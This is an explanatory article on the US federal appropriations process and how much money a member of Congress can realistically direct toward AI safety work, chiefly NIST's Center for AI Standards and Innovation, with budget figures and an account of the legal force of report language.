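# Directing US federal appropriations toward AI safety

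## How Congress decides what agencies may spend

Federal appropriations are the laws by which the United States Congress lets government agencies commit public money. The Constitution forbids taking money from the Treasury without one, and Congress writes new versions of most of them each year. Directing appropriations toward AI safety means using that yearly process to fund work on the dangers of advanced AI systems, or to set conditions on funding that support such work. Any member of Congress can try, but how far they get depends on a series of drafts, spending ceilings and votes that starts with the president's budget request and ends, usually late, with a signed law.

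The main federal example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science and technical standards, and received $10 million for fiscal 2026.

### What counts as AI safety spending

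AI safety spending pays for testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks. It also pays for research on making AI systems reliable and keeping them under human control, and for security work, such as stopping thieves from copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It does not include general AI research. A grant to find out why a model ignores an instruction to stop would count, but a grant to make a model better at forecasting the weather would not, even if the model also became more reliable.

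The budget has no heading for AI safety, so anyone adding up this money has to decide what counts. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026), by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, lists every Commerce Department account, and none is for AI. The House Appropriations Committee's press release, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026), lists AI with quantum technology and advanced manufacturing as something to invest in. A reader can't tell from that whether the money would go to building AI systems or to testing them. The committee also announced more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. The increase may well keep advanced technology away from rivals, but only the part that pays for testing,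 control research or model security adds to AI safety spending.

### The basic terms

An *appropriation* is a provision of law that gives an agency budget authority, which is permission to make commitments, such as contracts and salaries, that the Treasury must later pay. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, distinguishes this permission from outlays, which are the payments themselves. How quickly outlays follow depends on the activity. Each appropriation has an amount, a purpose and a period. The period is usually one fiscal year, which runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 (FY2027) began on 1 October 2026. Congress can also make money available for several years or until the agency has used it up. An agency may not exceed the amount or spend it for another purpose, and with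 limited exceptions it may not refuse to spend it.

An *authorization* is a law that creates or continues an agency, programme or activity. It may name a sum, but it provides no money, so a bill that "authorizes" $50 million for AI testing could pass both chambers without funding any tests. Under House and Senate rules, a sum named in an authorization is a ceiling on what appropriators may later provide, and appropriators are supposed to fund only programmes that an earlier law has authorized. That second requirement comes from the chambers' own rules, not from the Constitution or a general statute, so Congress can still fund an unauthorized programme. Saturno and Lynch note that the appropriation then serves, in effect, as its own authorization.

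An *account* is the unit to which an appropriations act assigns a sum. The acts consist mostly of unnumbered paragraphs, each giving one account a lump sum, often with conditions. NIST has three main accounts. CAISI is funded from the largest, Scientific and Technical Research and Services, which received $1.249 billion in FY2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. CAISI has no account of its own, so its share depends on more detailed instructions in the act or its accompanying documents.

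This section concerns *discretionary spending*, which Congress sets each year through appropriations measures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process*. *Mandatory spending* follows from permanent or multi-year law. Social Security payments, for example, continue unless Congress changes the law behind them. NIST's funding is discretionary, so its supporters have to secure it again every year.

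### From the president's request to a signed law

The president must send Congress a budget request by the first Monday in February, though it sometimes arrives late. Agencies then submit justifications, which detail how they plan to use the money and how they used the previous year's. For FY2027, the administration requested $729 million for the NIST account that funds CAISI, about 42% less than the account had in FY2026.

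Congress doesn't have to go along with a request. The administration wanted 9% less for the whole group of agencies that includes NIST. The House Appropriations Committee, under a chairman from the president's own party, wrote a bill that by its own count took off less than 1%. (The comparison is rough, because the committee and the Congressional Research Service use different accounting.)

The House and Senate Appropriations Committees write the bills. Each committee has twelve subcommittees, and each subcommittee drafts one annual bill. The bill for Commerce, Justice, Science and related agencies (CJS) funds NIST, along with the FBI, the federal prisons, NASA, the National Science Foundation and the National Weather Service.

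Early in drafting, the subcommittees need to know how much their bills can provide. In principle, the House and Senate agree on a budget resolution, which binds Congress's own procedure but isn't a law and never goes to the president. The report accompanying the resolution sets a total for the Appropriations Committee, which divides it among its twelve subcommittees. Each share is called a *subcommittee allocation*, or 302(b) allocation, after the section of the Congressional Budget Act that requires it. When the chambers can't agree on a resolution, they often set enforceable totals another way. The House committee's ceiling for the FY2027 CJS bill was $77.341 billion.

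The ceiling matters more for AI safety than almost anything else in the process. Once a subcommittee has used up its allocation, another $1 million for CAISI requires an equal cut, called an *offset*, elsewhere in the same bill. At this stage, CAISI therefore competes for money with prisons and space missions, but not with the Pentagon or the Department of Energy, which are funded in other bills.

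In the spring the subcommittees hold hearings to question agency officials about the budget request. They also use electronic forms to collect requests from members who don't sit on the Appropriations Committees. A member can ask for a level of funding for a national programme, for particular wording in the bill or its report, or for money for a named local project.

The subcommittee then holds a markup, a meeting at which members amend a draft and vote on it. The subcommittee's chair normally supplies the draft, so proposals the chair has already accepted have an advantage. The full committee then holds its own markup and reports the bill to its chamber. The House Appropriations Committee approved the FY2027 CJS bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026. The Republican majority rejected several amendments, including some that, in the committee's words, "expanded taxpayer spending without offsets".

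A written report accompanies the House bill, and usually the Senate one. In these reports, the committees tell agencies in detail what they want them to do with the money. This *report language* is not law unless the act incorporates it by reference, but Saturno and Lynch observe that agencies tend to heed it.

In the House, the Rules Committee decides in advance which amendments members may offer on the floor, and each usually gets ten minutes of debate. No Senate committee has this power. Senators can debate at length even whether to take up a bill, and unless all of them agree to move on, ending debate takes three-fifths of the Senate, normally 60 votes. A bill needs only a simple majority to pass, but it may need 60 votes to reach the final vote, which gives the minority party significant influence over most spending laws.

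Both chambers must then pass the same text. They can appoint a conference committee to negotiate one, or send amendments back and forth until one side accepts. The appropriators also negotiate a joint explanatory statement, which serves the same purpose for the final act as the committee reports did for the earlier versions and settles conflicts between those reports. The president then signs or vetoes the bill. The FY2026 CJS bill became law on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, after which NIST could commit its full-year money.

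### Combined bills and stopgaps

Congress passed that CJS bill in one act with the bills for energy and water and for the interior and environment. Such a package is called a "minibus", or an "omnibus" if it includes most or all of the twelve bills. Congress combines bills largely because of the Senate's rules, under which each separate bill could need its own round of debate and its own 60 votes. A package also lets party leaders trade across subjects, since a senator who dislikes one part may vote for the whole to get another. This mostly helps an item the size of CAISI's budget, because a separate vote on $10 million is unlikely in a package worth many billions. But disputes that have nothing to do with AI can then hold up the item along with the rest of the package.

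A funding package can also fail because lawmakers attach too much to it. In early December 2026, some lawmakers wanted to add the annual defence policy bill and other priorities to a funding measure. Representative Rosa DeLauro, the top Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, flatly opposed this and warned that the additions could make the whole effort fail, according to Rosenberg (2026) in *Quote of the Day*.

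Since FY1977, Congress has enacted all its regular appropriations bills before the start of the fiscal year only four times, most recently for FY1997. To cover the gap, it passes a *continuing resolution*, a temporary law that keeps agencies funded. Recent resolutions have set funding at a rate based on the previous year's appropriations, in proportion to the days covered. Under simple proration, a resolution running from 1 October through 11 December (72 days of 365) would give the NIST account that pays for CAISI about $246 million of its $1.249 billion. Congress can make exceptions for particular programmes, and it occasionally extends a continuing resolution through the rest of the fiscal year.

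Most continuing resolutions also forbid agencies from starting new programmes. An existing office like CAISI can keep operating at roughly its previous funding level, but a new AI safety programme would ordinarily have to wait for a full-year act, even if both committees had already included it in their drafts.

If Congress passes neither a regular bill nor a continuing resolution, the affected agencies have to stop most of their operations, which is called a government shutdown.

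### Where fiscal 2027 stands

As of 4 December 2026, NIST was funded by a stopgap continuing resolution that expires on 11 December. The House passed it on 1 September, according to ABC News' *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections* (2026), and President Trump signed it the next day. None of the twelve regular appropriations bills had become law by 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*; the House had passed three and the Senate none.

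The Senate's texts came very late. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released two bills on 10 November, five more, including CJS, on 12 November, and the last five on 16 November. By mid-November, negotiators could compare a House committee version of the CJS bill with a Senate draft, but they had less than four weeks left, including a Thanksgiving recess.

Few people expected Congress to finish the regular bills. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate committee, told reporters in November that he heard nobody talking about getting them done (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). The argument was over how long the next stopgap should last, and the midterm elections had raised the stakes, because Democrats will take control of both chambers in January. *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, reported that Senator Patty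 Murray, the Senate committee's top Democrat, wanted a stopgap for everything into early 2027 to give the new majority the most leverage. DeLauro, the likely next chair of the House committee, said on 1 December that she favoured one lasting into mid-March (Rainey, *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War*, 2026). The White House suggested 31 March. Tom Cole, the current House chair, still hoped for a package lasting to the end of September.

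Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify* reported that by 2 December negotiators were close to agreeing on a stopgap that would run until late March. The main obstacle was the war in Iran, since many Democrats wanted the stopgap to bar money for offensive operations there. Two days later they were still negotiating.

If a stopgap runs into March, the new Congress would probably decide the final CJS bill, including CAISI's FY2027 money. Bills that haven't become law expire when a Congress ends, so appropriators would have to formally start again, though they could reuse the 2026 drafts. If no measure becomes law in time, funding will lapse on 12 December and NIST would have to halt most of its work. By Trapnell's count, this would be the third lapse in 2026.

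## How much federal money one legislator can move

Whoever writes the final FY2027 bill will start from the FY2026 figures, the last ones Congress enacted. Those figures also help estimate how much of the federal budget one member of Congress can redirect, which nobody publishes. The amount is far smaller than the size of the budget suggests. In the bill that funds CAISI, only about 1% to 3% of the money moved between accounts from one year to the next, and hundreds of members were trying to influence where it went.

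### From the whole budget down to CAISI

The federal government's outlays (actual payments) were $7.40 trillion in FY2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026), which drew on Treasury figures. In February, *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office, projected outlays of $7.45 trillion, less than 1% above the actual total. Of that projection, $4.53 trillion (61%) was mandatory spending, $1.04 trillion (14%) was net interest on the debt and $1.88 trillion (25%) was discretionary spending.

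This table uses only budget authority because outlays can lag well behind the budget authority that permits them, which makes them a poor measure of what Congress decided in a particular year. By June 2026, Congress had provided $1.759 trillion in discretionary budget authority for FY2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Spending Proposals in the President's 2027 Budget* (2026). Projected discretionary outlays were higher, partly because agencies were still paying for commitments from earlier years. Dividing the CJS bill's budget authority by total outlays would mix the two measures.

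| FY2026 budget authority | Amount | Share of the layer above |
|---|---|---|
| All discretionary spending | $1.759 trillion | – |
| CJS bill | $78.011 billion | 4.4% |
| NIST | $1.847 billion | 2.4% |
| NIST's research account | $1.249 billion | 68% |
| NIST's AI work | $55 million | 4.4% |
| CAISI | $10 million | 18% |

The totals for the bill and for NIST come from the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*, a summary of the final act. The account figure comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

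On these figures, CAISI gets about $1 of every $7,800 in the CJS bill and about $1 of every $176,000 in discretionary budget authority. About 96% of NIST's research account goes to things other than AI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*, another summary of the act, mentions carbon dioxide removal, quantum information science and cybersecurity alongside AI. A member who wants more money for CAISI could take it from NIST's research account without cutting the FBI or NASA, but other NIST researchers would lose funding.

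### Why dividing by 535 gives the wrong answer

An equal share of the federal budget is probably a poor estimate of how much money one member of Congress can move. Divided among the 535 voting members, the budget comes to $13.8 billion each, which is more than 1,300 times CAISI's FY2026 funding.

Most of the $7.40 trillion does not go through the yearly appropriations bills. The House Budget Committee (2026), using Congressional Budget Office projections, put mandatory spending and interest at 75% of the 2026 budget. Changing mandatory spending usually takes a separate law and a much bigger political fight, and the Treasury has to pay the interest whatever appropriators do. Dividing only discretionary budget authority by 535 lowers the figure to $3.3 billion per member, which is still more than NIST's entire budget.

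Defence took $903 billion of what remained, leaving $857 billion. Congress had already committed $67 billion of that in laws passed before 2025, mostly the 2021 infrastructure law, and another $36 billion went to disaster relief and a few other special categories. This leaves $754 billion of ordinary nondefence funding, or $1.4 billion per member of Congress.

Even this money mostly keeps existing agencies running. In the CJS bill, the FBI's salaries and expenses account has $10.6 billion and the federal prisons' equivalent has $8.1 billion. Congress could cut either account, but the agents and guards are already on the payroll and the prisoners still have to be housed.

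Congress decides on each sum jointly, so it is a more basic mistake to treat one legislator's vote as worth 1/535 of the total. A representative can move almost any amount with 217 allies in the House, enough support in the Senate and a president willing to sign, but can't move any money without them.

The FY2026 CJS bill needed votes from both parties, so no single supporter could claim a fixed portion of it as their own. The parties' leaders also described it in opposite ways. According to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*, Senator Murray, a Democrat, highlighted the rejection of Trump's "draconian, misguided funding cuts" in her summary. Representative Cole, a Republican, presented the bill as support for the president's agenda.

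Members also have unequal influence over the text. The chair who drafts a bill has far more than a member who can only submit requests. A senator also has one of 100 votes in a chamber that must agree to the bill, compared with one of 435 for a representative.

Local projects offer a rough check, since they are the part of the bill where Congress does attach money to individual members' names. The House Appropriations Committee counted $1.05 billion for 1,011 projects that House members had requested in the FY2026 CJS bill. That averages about $2.4 million per House seat. Dividing the whole CJS bill by 535 would give each member $146 million, about sixty times as much. (Senators request projects too, but even a much larger sum for them would leave most of that gap.)

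It makes sense to measure a member's influence by how the final law would differ if that member had done nothing. Most accounts would be unchanged, because other members would have produced the same result. For a $10 million line that few others have noticed, the difference could be the whole $10 million.

### The trade inside a subcommittee ceiling

Unless the ceiling rises, more money for CAISI requires cuts elsewhere, and the FY2026 drafts contain several such trades. The House committee proposed adding $2.05 billion to NASA's Exploration account, which includes the programme to return astronauts to the Moon. It kept NASA's total at the previous year's level and cut every other NASA account, taking about two-thirds of the money from science missions. The Senate committee made a smaller trade at the National Science Foundation (NSF), adding $116 million for large research facilities and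 cutting $172 million from education programmes.

A lower total makes these trades harsher. The House committee's FY2026 bill provided $2.19 billion less than Congress had provided for FY2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. The committee gave the Justice Department $408 million more and NIST $123 million more, but cut NSF by $2.06 billion, almost as much as the whole reduction. For FY2027 the administration proposed a larger shift in the same bill, with $4.8 billion more for the Justice Department and $10.4 billion less for the science agencies.

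An account's size is therefore a poor guide to how contestable its money is. In FY2025 the FBI's salaries and expenses account was twelve times as large as NIST's research account, but the following year it changed by only $34 million, while NIST's changed by $392 million. Congress also contested the budget for export controls. The House committee wanted to raise the Bureau of Industry and Security from $191 million to $303 million, the Senate committee proposed $211 million, and the final act provided $235 million. At least $10 million of the increase was for enforcing export licences for semiconductors bound for China, so Congress can direct a sum the size of CAISI's budget when enough members care about the purpose.

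Small programmes can also lose all their funding. The National Space Council, a White House body that coordinates space policy, had received about $2 million a year through the CJS bill since FY2018 but got nothing in FY2026.

A $10 million offset for CAISI is easy to find in the budget, since it is about 0.1% of the federal prison system's salaries and expenses account, but it is harder to secure politically because most accounts have defenders. The Senate Appropriations Committee estimated that NSF's FY2026 funding would support more than 250,000 scientists, technicians, teachers and students. Many of them live in the districts of members who will vote on the bill, and CAISI has no comparable constituency. Offsetting a $100 million line would take a cut large enough for the losing agency to organise against it.

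Appropriators can sometimes make room for a programme without cutting another agency's new money. The FY2026 CJS bill had a ceiling of $78.011 billion, but the Congressional Research Service counts $82.619 billion of new appropriations in it, mainly because budget rules subtract certain savings from the bill's total. Congress took back $709 million that agencies had not yet committed. It also limited payments from the Crime Victims Fund, which holds money from criminal fines, and the rules treat the delay in paying out the rest as a saving. But the subcommittee already uses these savings to pay for existing programmes, so a new programme can't count on them.

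Emergency spending is usually exempt from the ceiling. A disaster relief law passed in December 2024, for example, gave CJS agencies an extra $3.37 billion. Congress can also provide mandatory money outside the ceiling through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget legislation by simple majority. The 2025 reconciliation law gave the federal prisons $5 billion to use through FY2029. Party leaders largely control both routes, so a member acting alone has little chance of using them, except perhaps when the leaders need that member's vote on a close bill.

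The ceiling seems more likely to fall than to rise. The House committee set its FY2027 ceiling for CJS $670 million below the FY2026 figure. The deficit also gives opponents of new spending a strong argument, since it reached $1.99 trillion in FY2026, the largest in five years. Rainey (2026) reported in *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year* that Maya MacGuineas, who leads a group that campaigns for smaller deficits, called on Congress to avoid any new deficit spending ahead of the 11 December deadline.

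### Estimating the movable margin

One way to estimate how much money is open to change is to track how much changed during the FY2026 process. This table does so for NIST and NSF, using Congressional Research Service figures in millions of dollars.

| | FY2025 | President's request | Senate committee | House committee | Final FY2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, total | 1,157 | 832 | 1,605 | 1,280 | 1,847 |
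| NIST's research account | 857 | 707 | 1,007 | 980 | 1,249 |
| NSF, total | 9,060 | 3,903 | 9,000 | 7,000 | 8,750 |
| NSF's research account | 7,177 | 3,276 | 7,177 | 6,373 | 7,177 |

The biggest differences are between the president's request and the final act. NSF received $4.8 billion more than the president requested. This is good evidence that Congress can overrule a president, but it is little help in estimating one member's influence. Both committees had rejected most of the cut, so one more supporter of NSF probably made hardly any difference.

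The gap between the House and Senate drafts is a more useful measure, because it is roughly what the negotiators still had to settle. For NSF the gap was $2 billion, and the final figure was seven-eighths of the way from the House's number to the Senate's. For NIST it was $325 million, but nearly all of that was for buildings, and the two committees were only $27 million apart on the research account. An extra $10 million for CAISI would have been more than a third of that $27 million, though only about 1% of the account.

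The final act gave the research account $243 million more than either committee had proposed. Money for named local projects probably explains part of the difference. These projects also distort the comparison with FY2025, because that year's full-year continuing resolution removed $223 million for them from the account. The account received $1.080 billion in FY2024, when it still included such projects. The increase from FY2024 is $169 million, compared with $392 million from FY2025.

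The same approach works for the whole CJS bill if increases to accounts are totaled separately from cuts. Between FY2025 and FY2026, the increases came to about $2.2 billion and the cuts to about $2.0 billion, for a net increase of $185 million. The increases and the cuts were each between 2% and 3% of the bill.

But about $1.6 billion of the increases went to five accounts, two of them at NIST, that had lost their local projects the year before. Much of that money may reflect the return of those projects rather than a change in priorities. The increases in all the other accounts came to about $600 million, or less than 1% of the bill. All the members of Congress together can therefore move an estimated $0.6 billion to $2.2 billion.

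These figures suggest only a rough scale for what one member can move. No formula converts them into an individual share, and dividing by 535 would repeat the earlier mistake. A well-placed member could plausibly add $10 million for a programme like CAISI without reopening the agreement between the chambers. Adding $100 million would be much harder, since that is nearly four times the gap between the chambers' drafts for the entire research account. In either case, a member without a seat on the subcommittee would usually need someone on it to take up the request.

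This method doesn't show who caused a change, and it misses disputes that leave funding unchanged. NSF's research account received the same amount in FY2026 as in FY2025, so it adds nothing to the estimate. Yet the House committee had proposed cutting it by $804 million, and the members who prevented that cut had a large effect on the budget. The method also ignores inflation, so it counts a level account as unchanged even though the money can pay for less each year. The FY2025 continuing resolution mostly repeated FY2024 levels, so some of the FY2026 changes may reflect two years of decisions.

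For AI safety, the most important omission from these figures is money moved within an account. If the subcommittee shifted $10 million from quantum research to CAISI, NIST's research account would still total $1.249 billion and none of the figures would change. A member who wanted this shift wouldn't have to take money from prisons or space missions, and might need only a sentence directing NIST how to divide the money it already had.

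## Funding requests and the wording that directs money

Every spring, members of Congress ask the appropriations subcommittees for particular sums and wording in the next year's bills. A sentence telling NIST how to divide its money usually begins as one of these requests, entered in a committee database. The effect of a successful request depends on whether the wording ends up in the law or in an accompanying document, and on how strongly the subcommittee phrases it.

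### From a member's office to the subcommittee

The window for requests is short. For FY2027, the House committee opened its database on 25 February 2026, and the CJS subcommittee stopped taking funding and wording requests on 13 March, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Guidance Overview* (2026). Members' offices set earlier deadlines so that they have time to sort the requests they receive. Rep. Hurd's office, for example, set a deadline of 9 March for CJS proposals on its intake form, *FY27 Programmatic and Language Appropriations Requests*. The Senate's deadline for CJS programme requests was 14 April, according to *Submission Deadlines* (2026), a table that appears to be the Senate's because it uses that chamber's term for earmarks. An AI safety group that missed the House deadline therefore had about a month to find a senator to submit its request.

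A *programmatic request* asks appropriators to fund a national programme at a stated level. The House Appropriations Committee's *Guidance for Programmatic and Language Requests* includes a model request in which a member asks for $70 million and names the account and the programme, a screening system for airport checkpoints. A *language request* asks for wording in the bill or its report that encourages or directs an agency to do something, such as opening a grant programme to more kinds of applicant. A member who wants CAISI to test more models could file a programmatic request for more money and a language request for a sentence about what to test. Neither would be an earmark, because CAISI is a federal office. A request that could benefit only one company or university might be an earmark, which would be subject to separate rules.

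The member's staff enter each request in the database, which works only on the House's internal network, and upload a letter signed by the member. Members often campaign for a programme with a joint letter, but signing one doesn't file a request. Each cosponsor has to enter the same request separately, and either upload the joint letter or include the request in a letter of their own. Under the House Appropriations Committee's guidance for the CJS bill, no office may file on behalf of another. A group that collected thirty signatures for CAISI but didn't get each signer's office to file could end up with a single request in the database.

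The database also makes members rank all their requests to a subcommittee, including money for local projects. They can then pick their ten most important programme and language requests across all twelve subcommittees. This ranking is probably a bigger obstacle for AI safety than the form. A member gets credit at home for a local project, while few voters will ever hear of CAISI, so a member could easily agree to file the CAISI request and then rank it near the bottom.

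The lists can be very long. The Office of Rep. Davids' *Agriculture Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Appropriations Requests*, which covers much more than agriculture, has 66 entries for the CJS bill alone. They include NIST's research account but not CAISI. If one House member in ten sent in that many, the subcommittee would have about 2,900 requests to read, many for the same programmes.

Subcommittee staff can include a request, include a modified version or leave it out, according to Aherne's Congressional Research Service report, *Appropriations Report Language* (2023). They can also move wording that a member wanted in the bill into the report. The House guidance includes an assurance that subcommittees will review the rankings, but no scoring system. Staff also use the agencies' budget justifications and hear directly from agencies and outside groups. Members can also argue for their requests.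 The CJS subcommittee scheduled a hearing for them on 26 March and accepted written testimony, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Member Day Hearing* (2026).

Since the subcommittee works under a fixed ceiling, a request presumably has better odds if the money can come from an account that is already growing, or if it needs no money at all. It should also help if several members rank it highly and one of them sits on the subcommittee. (These are guesses from how the process works, not published criteria.)

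### Where the words can go

The strongest place for a request is the bill itself, because only the bill becomes law, but it is also the hardest place to include a small programme. Congress used to write very specific sums into its bills. For FY1905, it gave the Justice Department $3,000 for stationery. A century later, it gave the department $124.1 million for administrative expenses and let officials decide how much to spend on stationery. Both examples come from *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), a manual by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO has since rewritten the manual's first three chapters, but *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2016) listed the chapter on these questions as still current.

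A lump sum, such as NIST's research account, covers several activities and gives officials room to adjust spending, which some legislators have resented. In 1935 Senator Arthur Vandenberg mocked one such appropriation by suggesting a law that would give the president $4.88 billion "to use as he pleases" and fine anyone who did not like it $1,000.

The bill often gives only a total, so the committee usually divides the money in its report. In FY2023, the House committee's health bill put $225 million into an account for birth defects and disabilities, and the committee's report split that sum among specific purposes. A programmatic request for something as small as CAISI will therefore often produce, at best, a dollar amount in the committee's report.

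Appropriators also have a procedural reason to use reports. The main points of order, which are objections that a bill breaks the chamber's rules, don't apply to reports, according to an older Congressional Research Service brief. Committee members can amend the draft report at markup, but nobody can amend it directly on the floor.

The joint explanatory statement for the final act is usually the most authoritative source on what Congress intended, according to Aherne. Its funding table lists the final figures for accounts and for some of the activities within them. The statement doesn't have to repeat everything in the earlier reports. In the FY2026 Financial Services bill, for example, wording in the House report carries the same weight as the joint statement unless the statement specifically contradicts it (Congressional Record, 2026). A sentence that a member gets into a House report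 can therefore take effect months later, even if no one mentions it again.

Directions in reports depend on Congress passing a regular appropriations bill. Continuing resolutions normally come without a report, so none of the directions appropriators had drafted for FY2027 was in effect as of 4 December 2026.

### What each wording requires

Small differences in a bill's wording change what an agency may do with the same sum. "Not less than $20 million" is a minimum, so the agency may spend more. "Up to $20 million" is a maximum, and the agency can comply by spending nothing. "$20 million shall be for" means the agency can't use that sum for anything else. It is less clear from those words alone whether the agency may add money from the rest of the account, and a careful drafter would settle the point by writing "not less than" or "only".

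"Not to exceed" works like "up to". The Treasury Department's *Summary of FY 2027 Appropriations Language* proposes a clause that would let the department keep "not to exceed $43,000,000" until September 2028 for uses including financial audits, computer upgrades and cybersecurity programmes. Under that clause, the department could spend the whole sum on audits and none of it on cybersecurity.

An agency that spends more than the law allows violates the Antideficiency Act, which GAO describes as the only federal fiscal statute with both civil and criminal penalties. The act also covers caps and conditions within an appropriation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*. Supreme Court cases lend legal support to minimums too, because they back the view that officials may not refuse to commit money when Congress has required them to.

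Drafters usually attach these limits as a *proviso*, a clause that follows the main sum and starts with "Provided, That". Courts normally read a proviso as applying only to the subject of the main clause (Stiff 2021, *Regular Appropriations Acts*). They also presume that any change an appropriations act makes to permanent law lasts for one fiscal year, so a member who wins a minimum for CAISI will probably have to win it again the next year.

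Appropriators choose verbs in their reports to show how much freedom they mean to leave agencies. Aherne lists "encourages", "urges" and "supports" among the softer ones, while "directs" and "instructs" usually come with a specific task and often a deadline. The law firm Akin's summary of the AI provisions in one FY2026 spending package (Mondaq, 2026) has examples of both. The negotiators *encouraged* the Bureau of Labor Statistics to evaluate AI's effects on the economy, including lost jobs. They *directed* the White House budget office to write guidance on preparing agencies' data for AI and to brief the committees on its progress within 180 days.

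Neither verb creates a legal duty when it appears only in a report, but the choice of verb affects what the committee will ask about later. If the budget office missed its deadline, it would have to explain why, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics could probably say that it had considered the idea and had other priorities.

### Why report language usually does not bind

Congress doesn't pass committee reports or send them to the president, so the instructions in them are not law. Under GAO's rule for lump-sum appropriations, limits in a committee report or an agency's budget request legally bind the agency only if Congress also puts them in the appropriations act or another statute. If only a report divides up NIST's research account, NIST can lawfully divide the money differently.

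The best-known case on the subject is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the Indian Health Service ran a programme that diagnosed and treated disabled Native American children in the Southwest. The Service paid for the programme from a lump sum, and Congress had never specifically authorized or required it. In 1985 the Service ended the programme and moved the resources to a nationwide effort. Some of the people it had served sued, and a district court ordered the Service to restart it. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013).

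Justice David Souter wrote that the point of a lump-sum appropriation is to let an agency adapt to changing circumstances. To divide the money, an agency has to judge which programmes are likely to work, whether they fit its overall policies and whether it can afford them. Souter concluded that the law leaves these choices to the agency, and that courts can't review them as long as the money goes to purposes the statute permits. He added that Congress could always narrow the agency's choices by writing restrictions into the statute, "though not, as we have seen, just in the legislative history".

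If NIST ignored a sentence in a committee report directing $20 million to CAISI, CAISI's supporters would have little hope of getting a court to enforce it.

In *Second-Class Administrative Law*, Lawrence (2024) criticises the decision for protecting agencies from review however arbitrary their choices are, and says nobody has clearly defined which programmes count as lump sums. Souter relied on a tradition of courts staying out of these decisions, but Lawrence found no such tradition before 1993. The government's lawyer first raised the tradition explicitly in his rebuttal at oral argument.

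This is a serious objection to the Court's reasoning about judicial review, but it adds little to the legal force of report language. If courts began to review how agencies divide lump sums, NIST might have to give a sensible reason for ignoring a report, but the report still wouldn't be law.

Congress can give a report legal force by referring to it in the act. The FY2003 omnibus, for example, required the housing department to divide its salaries and expenses money as the report specified, unless it notified the committees of a change. The Senate's FY2027 bill for the State Department has a stronger clause, which would require funding of "not less than" the amounts in the explanatory statement's tables, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026). Most of the bill's global health programmes have figures only in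 those tables, so the clause would make those figures legal minimums.

Other clauses have less legal force than their wording suggests. For example, the FY2023 omnibus gave its explanatory statement the same effect as one from a conference committee. This established which document agencies should treat as official, but it probably didn't make every sentence binding, since a conference committee's statement isn't law either.

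### Why agencies usually follow it anyway

An agency that ignores instructions in a committee report has to ask the same committees for money again within a year. GAO warns that they may then cut its budget or move the instructions into the next bill, where the agency can't ignore them. In its report on the FY2021 CJS bill, the House Appropriations Committee warned that if agencies didn't respect its wishes, it could put the details in the law and take away their flexibility to move money. Congress sometimes writes such details into law. In *Financial Services and General Government*, their summary of the FY2026 bill, House Appropriations Committee Democrats cited stronger wording that set individual small-business grant levels "in law".

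Agencies also deal with appropriators throughout the year. They ask for approval before moving certain kinds of money within an account, as the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Controls of Agency Decisions* describes. Sometimes they negotiate a report's wording before the committee publishes it, so they may already have agreed to the instruction. Appropriators also track what agencies owe them. In the FY2026 Financial Services statement, which the Senate Appropriations Committee also published, they told each agency to list every report and briefing it owed, with the due date and responsible office.

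The evidence that agencies comply is thinner than many descriptions of the process suggest. Aherne found no systematic review. The best study she cites, by Laura Dolbow in 2018, found that the Food and Drug Administration complied with most of the report directions it received. Research from the 1960s found strong anecdotal evidence that agencies tried to comply. But Dolbow studied only one agency, and an agency can follow most of its directions and still ignore many. These studies are also a weak guide to how agencies will act under an administration willing to withhold money Congress has approved.

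### A direction without money

Some directions cost almost nothing, which makes them easier to get than new funding. The Senate committee released its FY2027 Financial Services bill, which funds the Treasury, on 16 November 2026. According to MeriTalk (2026), a news site about government technology, appropriators worried in the accompanying statement that AI models could endanger the financial system by exploiting "zero-day" vulnerabilities at financial institutions. These vulnerabilities are software flaws that the maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses them. The committee directed Treasury to brief lawmakers within 180 days of the bill becoming law on the risks and what it was doing to reduce them.

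The same proposal shows how much an instruction's force depends on where it appears and which verb it uses. The bill itself would require Treasury to submit a detailed cybersecurity spending plan within 30 days. The committee only *encouraged* the General Services Administration to brief it on a programme for checking the security of cloud services. If all of this took effect, Treasury would break the law if it didn't submit the plan, and would have to explain itself if it skipped the AI briefing. The General Services Administration could probably skip its own briefing with little consequence.

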